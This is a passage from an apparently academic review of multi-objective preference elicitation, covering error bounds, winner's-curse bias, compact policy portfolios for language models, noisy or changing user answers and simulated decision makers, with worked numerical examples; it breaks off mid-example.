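In *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization*, Durand and Gagné measure how much error a choice can tolerate. They give each option a preference radius. If every option's estimate is within its own radius of the true value on every objective, the user's best option still comes out on top. With linear utility, this holds if

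Δ > ρ* + ρ,

where Δ is the difference in utility between the best option and another one, and ρ* and ρ are their radii.

For the user with w = 0.55, B beats A by 0.5 and C by 1.5. If the system estimates B's values to within 0.25, then to confirm that B is best it must estimate A's to within 0.25 but C's only to within 1.25. If the utility of a single run has a standard deviation of 2 and each radius must cover two standard errors, the system needs 256 runs each of A and B but only 11 of C.

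For a user with w = 0.59, B beats A by only 0.1, and the same calculation gives 6,400 runs of each. That many runs would hardly be worthwhile, since choosing A by mistake would leave this user only 0.1 worse off.

Strict requirements leave much less room for error. Suppose a user insists on at least 6.5 on the second objective and then wants as much as possible of the first. Their best policy is D, worth (4, 7), and its radius can't exceed 0.5. If the system underestimates D's second value by more than 0.5, it rejects D and selects C, which gives the user nothing on the first objective. If it overestimates B's second value by 0.5, it selects B and violates the requirement. If the user requires at least 7, D has no margin for error.

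The combined bound is useless in such cases, because utility jumps at the requirement and no finite L exists. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They added errors to the known values of the ten Pareto-optimal policies for a simulated submarine that trades treasure against time. They drew 1,000 random sets of parameters for each kind of utility function.

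Raising every value by the same amount never changed the choice under linear utility, because it raised every policy's utility equally. With a strict time limit, even tiny errors caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong. In one case, a policy collected 18.5 units of treasure in 14 steps, but the limit was 13. Overestimating every value by 2.5 made this policy appear to meet the limit and moved it from eighth place to first. Utility based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point was less sensitive to errors than utility with a strict time limit, but more sensitive than linear utility.

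Errors that differed between policies affected all three kinds of utility. Linear utility still led to fewer wrong choices than the other two, and to much smaller losses than time-limit utility.

### Weights that hardly matter

A large error in the weights can be harmless if the policies barely differ in the direction of the error. Suppose A and C score 5.0 on a third objective and B scores 5.1. The user's true weights are 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, but the system estimates 0.11, 0.09 and 0.80.

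| Policy | Values | True utility | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 5.0) | 5.40 | 5.10 |
| B | (6, 6, 5.1) | 5.82 | 5.28 |
| C | (0, 10, 5.0) | 4.60 | 4.90 |

The estimate of the third weight is four times too high, but the system still picks B. The system would learn little about that weight from a comparison of these policies, because the difference of 0.1 on the third objective changes the user's utility by only 0.02.

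Shao and colleagues prove their cube-root bound using the fact that an error in a weight has little effect on utility when no policy reaches far in the corresponding direction. For example, if even the basis policy chosen for a direction reaches only 0.01 along it, an error of 5 in that direction's weight changes any policy's utility by at most 0.05.

The error stops being harmless if the available policies change. If the system later learns a policy with values (2, 2, 8), it estimates that policy's utility as 6.80 and switches to it from B. The policy's true utility is 3.20, so the user loses 2.62 in utility. A system that adds policies should therefore ask the user new questions whenever a new policy differs from the old ones in a direction that its earlier questions did not test.

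### The wrong kind of utility function

More answers reduce the utility error only if the system's model can represent the user's utility. Suppose that utility is the smaller of the two objectives, the policies are worth (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and the system models utility as a weighted sum. Whatever the scale of the weights, the utility error is at least 2.2 for one of the policies, however many questions the user answers. The system never selects the balanced policy, for the same reason that the linear method failed on the five-arm bandit, so the user gets a utility of 0 instead of 4.

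The same assumption can increase the front error. Only four of the ten submarine policies are best for some weighted sum, so a system that trains its policies on weighted sums may never find the other six.

Nonlinear utility can disrupt training even when the system knows the utility function exactly. Vamplew and colleagues give an example with three objectives, in which utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. Going left leads to a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which are both worth 9. Going right leads to (8, −3, −3), worth 7. Because the two options on the left are equally good, the system picks between them at random and learns their average, (7, −3, −3), which is worth only 5. The system therefore goes right, and the user gets 7 instead of 9.

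This is called value function interference. It can't happen here with linear utility, because the average of two equally good vectors is just as good. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, 1,493 fewer trials (almost 30% of all trials) ended with the worse policy, but the rule did not eliminate the problem.

Another mistake is to apply a correct utility function to the wrong quantity. *Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* compares two versions of Thompson sampling in its experiments. The first estimated each arm's average outcome vector and then applied the user's utility function to it. The second applied the function to every outcome and averaged the results. When the user had a minimum requirement, the two versions favoured different arms, and the second settled on the wrong one. The second version would be correct for a user who cares about each run separately.

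### The highest estimate is usually too high

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decisions in general, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The option with the highest estimate is estimated at least as high as the truly best option, but its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

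For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, the overestimate averages 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their figures for unequal options, but the overestimate still shrinks as the true values move further apart.

An overestimate of utility is different from user regret. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes a related distinction between researchers who compare the winning estimate with the selected option's true value and those who compare it with the value of the truly best option. Suppose the system compares only policies A and B, with true utilities of 5.5 and 6, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate averages 6.35, which is 0.35 above the best policy's true utility and 0.53 above the average true utility of the policy selected. But the user's regret, the utility lost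 by sometimes selecting A, averages only 0.18, because the system picks B 64% of the time. The main danger is that the system reports a utility of 6.35 and stops training or asking questions too early.

Because of selection bias, δ in the combined bound has to cover the errors of all the policies at once. If 50 policies have independent normal errors, the highest error averages about 2.2 standard deviations, so a typical error for one policy would be too small a value for δ.

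*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the overestimate when the candidates differ in quality:

(1 − h²) σκ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate. With ten candidates, σ = 1 and h² = 0.5, the overestimate averages 0.77. An error shared by all the candidates would be added to this, but a fresh set of tests removes it on average.

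A Bayesian system corrects the bias by moving each estimate towards the mean of a prior distribution, and moves it further when there is less data. Suppose the prior distribution of a policy's utility has a mean of 5.5 and a variance of 1, and the result of a single run has a variance of 10. A policy that averages 7.0 over 5 runs gets a corrected estimate of 6.0, while one that averages 6.6 over 100 runs gets 6.5, so the correction reverses their order. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior distribution. Running the selected policy again is simpler and gives an unbiased estimate without one.

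With several objectives, luck can also determine which policies the system keeps. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports that in noisy simulations of quantum control, the points on the apparent Pareto front were lucky outliers that new measurements of the same solutions failed to reproduce. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) instead averages over the uncertainty about which solutions are on the front. This method found better and more varied trade-offs than treating the noisy front as correct.

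New measurements don't fix a wrong model of the user. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and the analysts use separate data to choose an option and to evaluate it. The option with the highest predicted outcome is still worth nothing, because optimisation leads to the region where the model is wrong. A utility model could likewise predict most of a user's answers and still be wrong about the one unusual policy it ranks first. Before deploying that policy, the system should ask the user to compare it with something familiar.

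### Compact portfolios for language models

A larger set of policies reduces the front error, but training and checking many language models is expensive. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small set that works for every weight vector. Their algorithm, PALM, guarantees that for each weight vector w, at least one policy in the set has a weighted reward of at least

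(1 − a) × best(w) − b,

where best(w) is the highest weighted reward possible and a and b are tolerances. The reward can include a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

PALM lays out a grid of weight vectors, spaced more closely where a weight is small, and trains a new policy only where the existing policies might not be good enough. To check this without training, it uses several upper bounds on best(w). One holds because best(w) is convex, so its value at a weight vector between two others is at most the corresponding weighted average of its values at those two.

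In the running example, suppose the system has trained A at w = 1 and C at w = 0, each worth 10 at its own weight. At w = 0.5 the upper limit is also 10, but A and C are worth only 5, so the system trains a policy there and finds B. At w = 0.6 the limit is now 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, while A and B are each worth 6. The relative gap between the limit and the best policy is largest here, at about 12%, so with a tolerance of 15% the system can stop after three training runs. Finally, PALM removes policies that the others make unnecessary.

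Kim and colleagues prove that for d objectives, the portfolio contains at most

d(2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where smaller values of μ and α give tighter tolerances. The relative tolerance a is at most 2μ, and b also shrinks with α and μ. For two objectives, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is about 557 policies, far more than the method needed in practice. If training finds only nearly optimal policies, its error simply adds to the tolerances, as ε does in the combined bound. The proof also has a similar structure, because moving from one weight vector to a nearby one and back incurs the same error twice.

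The researchers tested PALM on four tasks. For one, they fully retrained a small language model to give brief, helpful answers to maths problems. For HelpSteer, a set of general requests, they trained an add-on to the same model. For the other two, they mixed existing models' predictions as they generated text, which required no new training. The table shows the largest portfolio for each task. The last three columns give the worst relative loss over a sample of test weights, compared with a policy made specifically for each weight.

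| Task | Grid | Policies made | Policies kept | PALM | Even spacing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 2 objectives | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety, 2 objectives | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| Assistant, 3 objectives | 61 | 14 | 6 | Below 0.01% | 1.0% | 26% |
| HelpSteer, 4 objectives | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

The comparison favours PALM somewhat, because it produced up to 14 policies before choosing which to keep, while the other methods produced only as many as they kept. However, PALM also generally did better than a version of itself that used an evenly spaced grid and produced a similar number of policies. PALM's lead was less consistent when fewer policies were kept. With two policies on the safety task, for example, even spacing did about equally well.

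Evenly spaced weights can produce nearly identical policies. On the safety task, the researchers asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with equal weights and the one trained only for safety gave almost the same answer, that it was not wrong. PALM's third policy, with a weight of about 0.70 on the first objective, answered that it was generally considered wrong. This example shows that the gap between two policies' weights is a poor measure of how differently they behave, though it doesn't show which policy is better overall.

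The HelpSteer experiment is also a practical example of weights that hardly matter. The reward model scores 19 qualities, but the researchers built their portfolios using only four that overlapped little. When they tested these portfolios on weights over all 19, the losses were only moderately higher.

A portfolio controls the front error for every user with linear utility, but each user still has to find the right policy in the portfolio. The experiments measured how well the best policy in the portfolio performed at known weights, without users, so their results don't include the utility error.

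### More questions or more training?

How to divide effort depends on how quickly each kind of error shrinks. Consider a smooth Pareto front on which the policy trained for weight t has the value vector

(10(1 − (1 − t)²), 10(1 − t²)).

A user with weight w who gets this policy loses exactly 10(w − t)². Suppose the system has trained policies at evenly spaced weights, g apart, and its estimate of w is off by at most e. The nearest policy is at most g/2 from the estimate, so the loss is at most

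10(e + g/2)².

If e and g/2 are both 0.1, either error alone would cause a loss of at most 0.1, but together they can cause a loss of 0.4. The next table gives the largest possible loss when every answer is correct and halves the range of possible weights.

| Questions | 6 policies | 11 policies | 21 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.306 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 0.116 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
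| 8 | 0.104 | 0.027 | 0.007 |

After two questions, asking two more helps more than going from 6 to 21 policies. After six questions, the system with 6 policies can gain almost nothing from asking more, because the gaps between its policies cause nearly all the loss. If the answers contain random mistakes, halving e takes about four times as many answers, so questions lose their advantage sooner.

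Early answers also make training more effective. If they show that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, six policies spread over that range are 0.04 apart instead of 0.2, and the loss caused by the gaps falls from 0.1 to 0.004.

On a real problem the shape of the front is unknown, but the system can estimate how much it could gain from more questions or more training. The maximum regret within the learned set is the most that further questions could save, and PALM's upper limits give the most that a missing policy could add. Suppose the system has only A and C, and the user's answers so far put w between 0.45 and 0.6. If it chooses A, the user can lose at most 1 compared with C. But at w = 0.5 a missing policy could be worth up to 5 more than either, so the system should train before asking more questions.

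Training at w = 0.5 produces B, which beats A and C throughout the remaining range, apart from a tie with A at 0.6, so more questions about these three policies would not change the choice. Training at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 would find no policy worth more than 6, so by convexity no policy can be worth more than 6 at any weight in between. The system could then stop with B and lose nothing, without learning that w is 0.55.

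This conclusion holds only if each training run finds the best policy for its weights. Deep reinforcement learning runs may fail to do this, so a system that has stopped asking the user questions may still need to repeat training from different random starting points.

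## What if the user's answers are noisy, inconsistent or changing?

A user may say they prefer policy B to policy A, then say the opposite a week later. They may have pressed the wrong button once (a slip), or they may like the two policies almost equally, so either answer was possible (a near-tie). They may be unable to compare the policies and have picked one only because the system required an answer. Or they may have changed their mind. The recorded answers are the same in all four cases, but the system should form different beliefs about the user's preferences in each.

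The table starts from five equally likely weights. It assumes a 10% error rate for slips and for the change of mind, and logistic errors with λ = 1 for near-ties.

| w | Slip | Near-tie | Change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.43 |

If mistakes are equally common on all questions, the two answers cancel out and the system's estimate of w is unchanged. If mistakes happen mostly on close questions, the contradiction is evidence that A and B are worth about the same to the user, so w is probably near 0.6. If the user changed their mind, only the second answer counts. The table has no column for a user who can't compare the policies, because every weight in it implies that they can.

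### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option for the user, and the system repeats the question "A or B?" until it assigns at least 90% probability to one of them. The user answers incorrectly 20% of the time, independently on each question.

| Error rate the system assumes | Lead one answer needs | Average number of questions | Confidence when it stops | How often it is right |
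|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 98% | 80% |
| 20% | 2 | 2.9 | 94% | 94% |
| 40% | 6 | 10 | 92% | 99.98% |

A system that underestimates how often the user answers wrongly stops after one answer and is far too confident. If it overestimates the error rate, it is almost always right but asks more than three times as many questions as it needs.

When two options are nearly tied, assuming the wrong noise level can also distort the estimated weight. A user with w = 0.55 and λ = 1 picks B over A 62% of the time. After many repetitions, a system that assumes λ = 1 infers a utility difference of 0.5, and so the correct weight. A system that assumes λ = 5 infers a difference of 2.5 from the same 62%, so it estimates w as 0.35 and chooses C, which lowers the user's utility by 1.5.

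A second question can expose this error. The same user picks B over C 82% of the time, which under λ = 5 implies an impossible weight of 1.15. The answers to the two questions imply the same weight only if λ = 1, so a system that varies its questions can learn the noise level along with the weight.

Slips and near-ties can also occur together. If the user answers at random in a share s of cases, and the logistic model gives an answer the probability p in the others, its likelihood becomes

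s/2 + (1 − s)p.

The first term limits the effect of a careless answer to an easy question. Suppose a user with w = 0.1 accidentally picks A over B. With λ = 1 and no allowance for slips, this one answer multiplies the odds of w = 0.9 over w = 0.1 by 142. With s = 5%, it multiplies them by about 30, which a few correct answers can reverse.

### How consistent people are

Researchers can estimate error rates by asking people the same question twice. If a person errs independently with probability e each time, the two answers agree with probability

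(1 − e)² + e².

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. In *Experience and rationality under risk* and *Ambiguity preferences for health*, people repeated choices they had found close to a tie. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Comparison | Same answer | Implied error rate |
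|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies, all pairs | 68.0% | 20% |
| Chatbot replies, slight preference at first | 58.6% | 29% |
| Risky options, near a tie | 70.8% | 18% |
| Uncertain health outcomes, near a tie | 76% | 14% |

The 5% error rate that Reymond and colleagues assume would produce 90.5% agreement, well above all of these figures. The figures for near-ties come from deliberately hard questions, so they overstate the errors on easy ones. The chatbot figures could also include some real changes of mind over the three days. On the other hand, people may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

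Options with many features seem to be even harder to choose between consistently. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, participants chose between two packages of care or neither. When asked the same question again, they made the same choice only 57.9% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin between the two packages.

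Unreliable answers can still produce a reliable estimate. The health study used a series of choices to estimate the point where each person was indifferent. When the researchers repeated the procedure, the new values had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the old ones, although about a quarter of the repeated choices had flipped. In the study of risky options, flips were about equally common in both directions, which fits random errors better than a shift in preferences.

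People's choices are more stable than the exact numbers they give. In *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care*, 48 people answered questions twice. All but one gave the same answer on whether they would take a test, but of the 42 who named the most they would pay both times, only 14 gave the same amount. This is partly because the choice was easy, since the great majority wanted the test.

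Some answers may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares each person's ratings for pairs of similar prompts in datasets used to train chatbots. In one dataset, PRISM, the typical person gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. Some of these differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical. But if people make up many of their answers on the spot, a better error model won't recover preferences from those answers.

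*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with inconsistency by testing its models only on strong preferences. That makes sense for a test set, but a system estimating w should keep the weak preferences too, because a near-tie between A and B means w is close to 0.6.

### When the user can't compare

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues let the user choose one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The researchers treat "incomparable" as a sign that the objectives conflict, whereas most systems treat it as a failure and discard it.

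If two options are equal, slightly improving one makes it the better option, but incomparable options can remain incomparable. For example, a user who can't choose between A (10, 0) and C (0, 10) probably still can't after A improves to (10.1, 0.1).

The model gives each option a vector of utilities, one per objective, instead of a single number. Let δ be the first option's vector minus the second's. The researchers require the most likely answer to be:

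- "first" if δ is very large and positive on every objective, and "second" if it is very large and negative on every objective;
- "equal" if δ is zero;
- "incomparable" if δ is very large and positive on some objectives and very large and negative on others.

Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. With S the sum of the entries of δ, and D the distance from δ to the nearest vector whose entries are all the same, the scores are

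first: S/2, second: −S/2, equal: α, incomparable: γD + β.

The constants α and β describe how readily the user gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive they are to conflict. With one objective, D is always 0, and removing the last two answers gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The table uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, and treats the policies' values as the user's utilities.

| First and second option | δ | First | Second | Equal | Incomparable |
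|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) and (6, 6) | (0, 0) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |
| (8, 7) and (6, 6) | (2, 1) | 50.7% | 2.5% | 30.7% | 16.1% |
| (6, 6) and (10, 0) | (−4, 6) | 6.8% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 85.5% |

Fitting such a model means minimising a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the user's answers. If the loss is convex, a computer can find the best fit by repeatedly adjusting the model to lower the loss. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for all four answers.

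The proof assumes that such a model exists and uses the line δ = (x, −x), along which one objective improves as the other gets worse.

1. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" must be the most likely of four answers, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss is finite.
2. A convex function that rises anywhere must keep rising at least as fast. One that stays finite at both ends therefore has to be flat, so "incomparable" has the same probability p all along the line.
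3. In the middle, where δ is zero, "equal" must be more likely than p. This also means that p is below 1/2.
4. If the probability of "equal" stayed above zero at one end, convexity would make it at least as high there as in the middle, and so above p. But "incomparable" has to win at the ends, so the probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both.
5. "First" and "second" then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Neither can reach p, and p is below 1/2, so both must have a positive probability. By the argument in step 2, they are also flat.
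6. Since the other three probabilities never change, "equal" can't change either. It is zero at the ends, so it is zero in the middle, which contradicts step 3.

In practice, fitting can get stuck on a poor solution. The researchers' error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink as the user answers more questions. With two objectives, they can avoid getting stuck by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they leave the case of three or more objectives open.

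Even a perfect fit leaves some of the user's preferences undetermined, because the probabilities depend only on S and D. With three objectives, δ = (3, 0, 0) and δ = (−1, 2, 2) both have a sum of 3 and a D of √6, so the model can't distinguish a gain on one objective with no losses from a loss on one and gains on the other two. The answers determine the sum of the utilities. With two objectives, they also determine the separate utilities, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit equally well. The policy that is best at equal weights can always be recovered, but the guarantees for other policies are weaker with three objectives and ensure nothing with four or more.

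The model also doesn't learn how the user trades off the objectives, and someone still has to decide how much water to release from the reservoir tomorrow. On one view, whatever they choose implies a trade-off, so calling the options incomparable only delays the comparison. Refusing to compare can also leave the user worse off. A user who has A might accept C in exchange because neither seems better, then accept (9, 0) for C for the same reason, and end up with less than they started with.

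When users are forced to choose, their answers may not reflect a trade-off they had already settled on. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted more, and in which people who could defer chose more consistently than those who had to choose.

A system can respect both points by representing the user with a range of weights instead of one, and counting a preference as clear only if every weight in the range agrees. If the range is 0.5 to 0.65, the user clearly prefers B to C but has no clear preference between A and B, because that preference switches at 0.6. The system can use minimax regret to choose between them. For weights in this range, B falls short of the best option by at most 0.5 and A by at most 1, so the system recommends B.

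### When preferences change

The anchoring that Sun and colleagues measured suggests that people partly construct their preferences while answering. Wierzbicki's learning phase is based on the assumption that people need to explore before they decide. Campigotto (2010), in *A Reactive Search Optimization approach to interactive decision making*, adds that users may introduce new objectives once they see what is possible, without noticing that their judgment has changed.

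A changed request doesn't always mean a changed utility function. Chen and colleagues describe a clinician who lowers the target for tumour coverage after seeing that every plan that meets it brings the bladder close to its dose limit. The clinician may have the same priorities but a better idea of what is achievable. Their system assumes that all the stated bounds reflect one fixed bound, so if we leave out its initial belief, requests for 95% and later 92% lead to an estimate near 93.5%, although the clinician now wants 92%.

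One remedy is to discount old answers by raising the likelihood of each to the power ρᵏ, where k is the number of answers since then and ρ is slightly below 1. Suppose a user has said "B" to "A or B?" ten times and then switches permanently to "A". The system needs 11 new answers to favour A without discounting, but only three with ρ = 0.8. But with this ρ, the system never has more than five answers' worth of evidence, so it remains uncertain even about a user who never changes.

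Campigotto's system, an evolutionary search, discounts earlier answers only after detecting a change in the user's preferences. It asks the user to rank a few solutions at intervals and checks how well its current model predicts the ranking. If accuracy falls by more than 0.1 from one round to the next, the system multiplies the weight of all earlier answers by 1 minus the fall. If accuracy falls by 0.5 or more, it drops those answers entirely and restarts the search from random solutions.

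In the test, a simulated user's utility function changed four times during 2,000 generations of search. Each figure is the median, over 500 runs, of the distance between the solution found and the best one for the user's current preferences.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep all answers | More than 35% off after the last change |
| Use only the latest round | More than 30% off between the third and fourth changes, then full recovery in three rounds |
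| Detect changes and discount | Mostly within 10% with ten solutions per round; within 1% two rounds after the last change |

The first method failed partly because its solutions had all clustered around those the user previously preferred. Updating the belief about the user's preferences is therefore not enough if the system no longer has the policies the user now wants.

A user's slips can also trigger such a detector. If each round consisted of ten independent comparisons and the model predicted 80% of them correctly, accuracy would fall by more than 0.1 about 20% of the time by chance. Larger rounds or a higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but delay the response to a real change.

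In *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts*, Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues (2024) simulated users who cared about only two of 4, 10 or 20 objectives and changed their priorities in the third of nine rounds. Using only the answers from the latest round gave the worst final solutions at every severity of change, probably because five ranked solutions give too little information about so many objectives. Dropping old answers only after detecting a change gave the best final solutions. But the detector reacts only when an objective that the system has been ignoring starts to matter. It would miss a user who moved from w = 0.55 to w = 0.65, although that changes the best policy from B to A.

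### Letting users correct their answers

When a user gives conflicting answers to "A or B?", the simplest way to find out why is often to ask again. The system can show both answers in one follow-up question and let the user correct one, call the policies equal, say they can't compare them, or confirm that they have changed their mind.

*Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in Relevance Feedback* (Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a search engine for scientific articles in which users rate how relevant keywords are. The system estimates how accurate each past rating is and highlights the doubtful ones. Users can change, delete or confirm a rating.

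In simulations, estimating accuracies made no difference if the user never responded to the highlights. If the user corrected the wrong ratings and confirmed the right ones, the results approached those of a system that knew which ratings were wrong. If the user corrected wrong ratings but never confirmed right ones, the method did worse than highlighting ratings at random, because it kept returning to the same correct rating. A system that questions an old answer therefore needs to let the user confirm it.

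Kangasrääsiö and colleagues also compared the new system with a simpler one in a study with 18 students, two of whom they excluded. On a five-point scale, participants rated how easy it was to notice their own mistakes at 3.5 with the new system and 2.9 with the simpler one (p = 0.09). They adjusted keywords 10.8 times per task with the new system and 5.5 times with the simpler one. This is modest evidence that people will use such a feature.

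Zintgraf and colleagues let users rearrange earlier rankings but kept the old comparisons alongside the new ones, and found no significant difference when they removed the contradictions. This suggests that random errors do little harm. But when a user deliberately corrects an answer, the system should delete the old one, since the user has said it is wrong.

### First answers or considered ones?

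When preferences change, user regret depends on whether it is measured with the earlier or later preferences. Suppose a user starts with w = 0.62 and settles on 0.55 after seeing more policies. Policy A's regret is 0 under the first weight and 0.5 under the second, while policy B's is 0.2 under the first and 0 under the second. A method that asks very few questions may choose A before the user has had a chance to reconsider.

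The considered answers usually deserve more weight, because the user knew more about the options when giving them. But later answers can also be worse, because people get tired and the system has influenced what they have seen. Suppose the system starts with a high estimate of w and shows only policies between A and B. The user gets used to having at least 6 on the first objective, so C, which has 0, looks like a severe loss. Their answers would then support the system's estimate, and more questions about policies between A and B would not reveal the problem.

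A rule that selects questions only for information or expected utility doesn't account for this influence. The designer can add a few questions from outside the favoured region and vary which objective the questions start from. For a stronger check, the designer can run two short sessions with different starting points and compare the resulting policies. If both sessions lead to B, the order of the questions probably didn't decide the result. If one leads to A and the other to B, more questions of the same kind may only strengthen whichever answer came first, so the user should compare the two policies directly.

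How much of this is worthwhile depends on whether the choice can be undone. A newsletter can follow its reader's latest answers because it can change again next week. Before a clinician treats a patient, it is worth repeating the comparison that decided the treatment, even if the system's estimate of the preferences already has little uncertainty.

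## How are these methods tested, and do simulated users resemble people?

Ideally, researchers would compare two elicitation methods by testing both on people, but people are expensive to recruit, get tired, and learn between trials. Someone who has tried one method already knows roughly what is achievable when they try the next, which may be why both Amsterdam traffic experts took longer with whichever format they used first. Giving each method to different people avoids this problem but requires more participants to average out the differences between them.

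A study with people also can't measure user regret directly. If a participant picks policy B, nobody knows how much utility they would have lost with A. Researchers therefore usually replace the participant with a simulated user, a program that answers according to a hidden utility function, and calculate its regret exactly. The program also runs quickly and keeps no data from earlier trials. Shavarani and colleagues needed over 4 million runs for their study of changing preferences, which would have taken about 670,000 hours with people at ten minutes per run.

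### Programmed users

The simplest simulated user calculates the utility of each option, adds random noise and picks the option with the higher result. Tests with such a user can show how many questions a method needs and how quickly random errors make its choices worse. But people's mistakes are not purely random, and in the 1990s Theodor Stewart studied other kinds of imperfection. In *Use of Piecewise Linear Value Functions in Interactive Multicriteria Decision Support* (1993), he looked for the design choices that make a method most robust to errors of judgment, and concluded that the method has to model nonlinear utility. Stewart (1996) simulated cases in which the system's model omitted an objective or mixed objectives.

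An omitted objective can mislead a system even when the user's choices don't contradict its model. Suppose the user with w = 0.55 also dislikes noise, and the noise from policy B lowers its utility to them by 1. They value A at 5.5, B at 5 and C at 4.5, so they prefer A to B and B to C. The system infers that w is above 0.6. If it settles on an average weight of 0.8, it will choose A over a quiet policy worth (8, 4), although the quiet policy would give this user 0.7 more utility than A.

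A program can also simulate a user who partly confuses two objectives, by replacing the true values V₁ and V₂ with

(1 − γ)V₁ + γV₂ and (1 − γ)V₂ + γV₁

before it calculates utility. With γ = 0.25, the user judges A as if it were worth (7.5, 2.5). A user with w = 0.65 would then prefer B, by 6 to 5.75, although A is really worth 6.5 to them. Shavarani and colleagues extended this device of Stewart's to simulate preferences that change partway through a session.

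*Machine Decision Makers as a Laboratory for Interactive EMO* (López-Ibáñez and Knowles, 2015) combines such flaws in a simulated user, or "machine decision maker", whose biases and inconsistencies are taken from earlier research. López-Ibáñez and Knowles used it to test an interactive evolutionary algorithm. They can switch each bias on or off to measure how much harm it does, which is very hard to do with people.

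Making simulated users more realistic can change how well a method performs in tests. In *Realistic Utility Functions Prove Difficult for State-of-the-Art Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms*, Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Knowles (2021) replaced the usual simple utility functions with an S-shaped one based on behavioural economics. Two leading algorithms then did not consistently find the user's favourite solutions, even with only two or three objectives. *An Interactive Decision Tree-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithm* cites such results as the reason for its new method, which tries to cancel out biases.

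*An Artificial Decision Maker for Comparing Reference Point Based Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz, 2021) describes another design, which has no utility function. The artificial decision maker gives the same reference points to several algorithms and pools the solutions they find. In a learning phase, it divides the pooled front into sectors and places the next reference point in the sector with the fewest solutions. It then picks the sector with the most solutions and, in a decision phase, seeks better and better solutions there. The test used four learning rounds and three decision rounds on four benchmark problems, each with three to nine objectives.

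This design scores exploration and refinement separately, so it can show that an algorithm explores well but refines poorly. It can't measure regret. It also settles on the region where the algorithms found the most solutions, which isn't in itself a reason for a person to want that region. Afsar and colleagues also leave out biases such as anchoring. They used an artificial decision maker again in *Comparing interactive evolutionary multiobjective optimization methods with an artificial decision maker*.

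In *Machine Learning-Based Decision-Maker For Benchmarking Interactive Multi-Criterion Decision-Making Procedures*, Yadav and Deb (2026) simulate the user with two neural networks. Given a solution, one network selects which objectives should improve and which may get worse, and the other sets the limits. The researchers can then count how many rounds methods such as STEM and NIMBUS need to reach a target solution. The limits come from a formula based on the distance to the target, with random variation to imitate inexact answers. The networks therefore reproduce a formula's behaviour, which may or may not resemble a person's.

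### A language model that sees only scores

None of these programs can test a system that takes requests in ordinary language. Ceyhan, of the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, therefore used a language model as the simulated user when testing ParetoChat, which turns such requests into solver settings.

In one example, a user asks for a balance between cost and delivery time. ParetoChat gives both equal weight and finds a solution that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes. The user then asks for about 30 minutes. ParetoChat treats this as a reference point and finds a solution that costs €25,000 and takes 34 minutes. When the user asks for something in between, ParetoChat limits both objectives to the range between the two solutions and finds one that costs €14,000 and takes 35 minutes.

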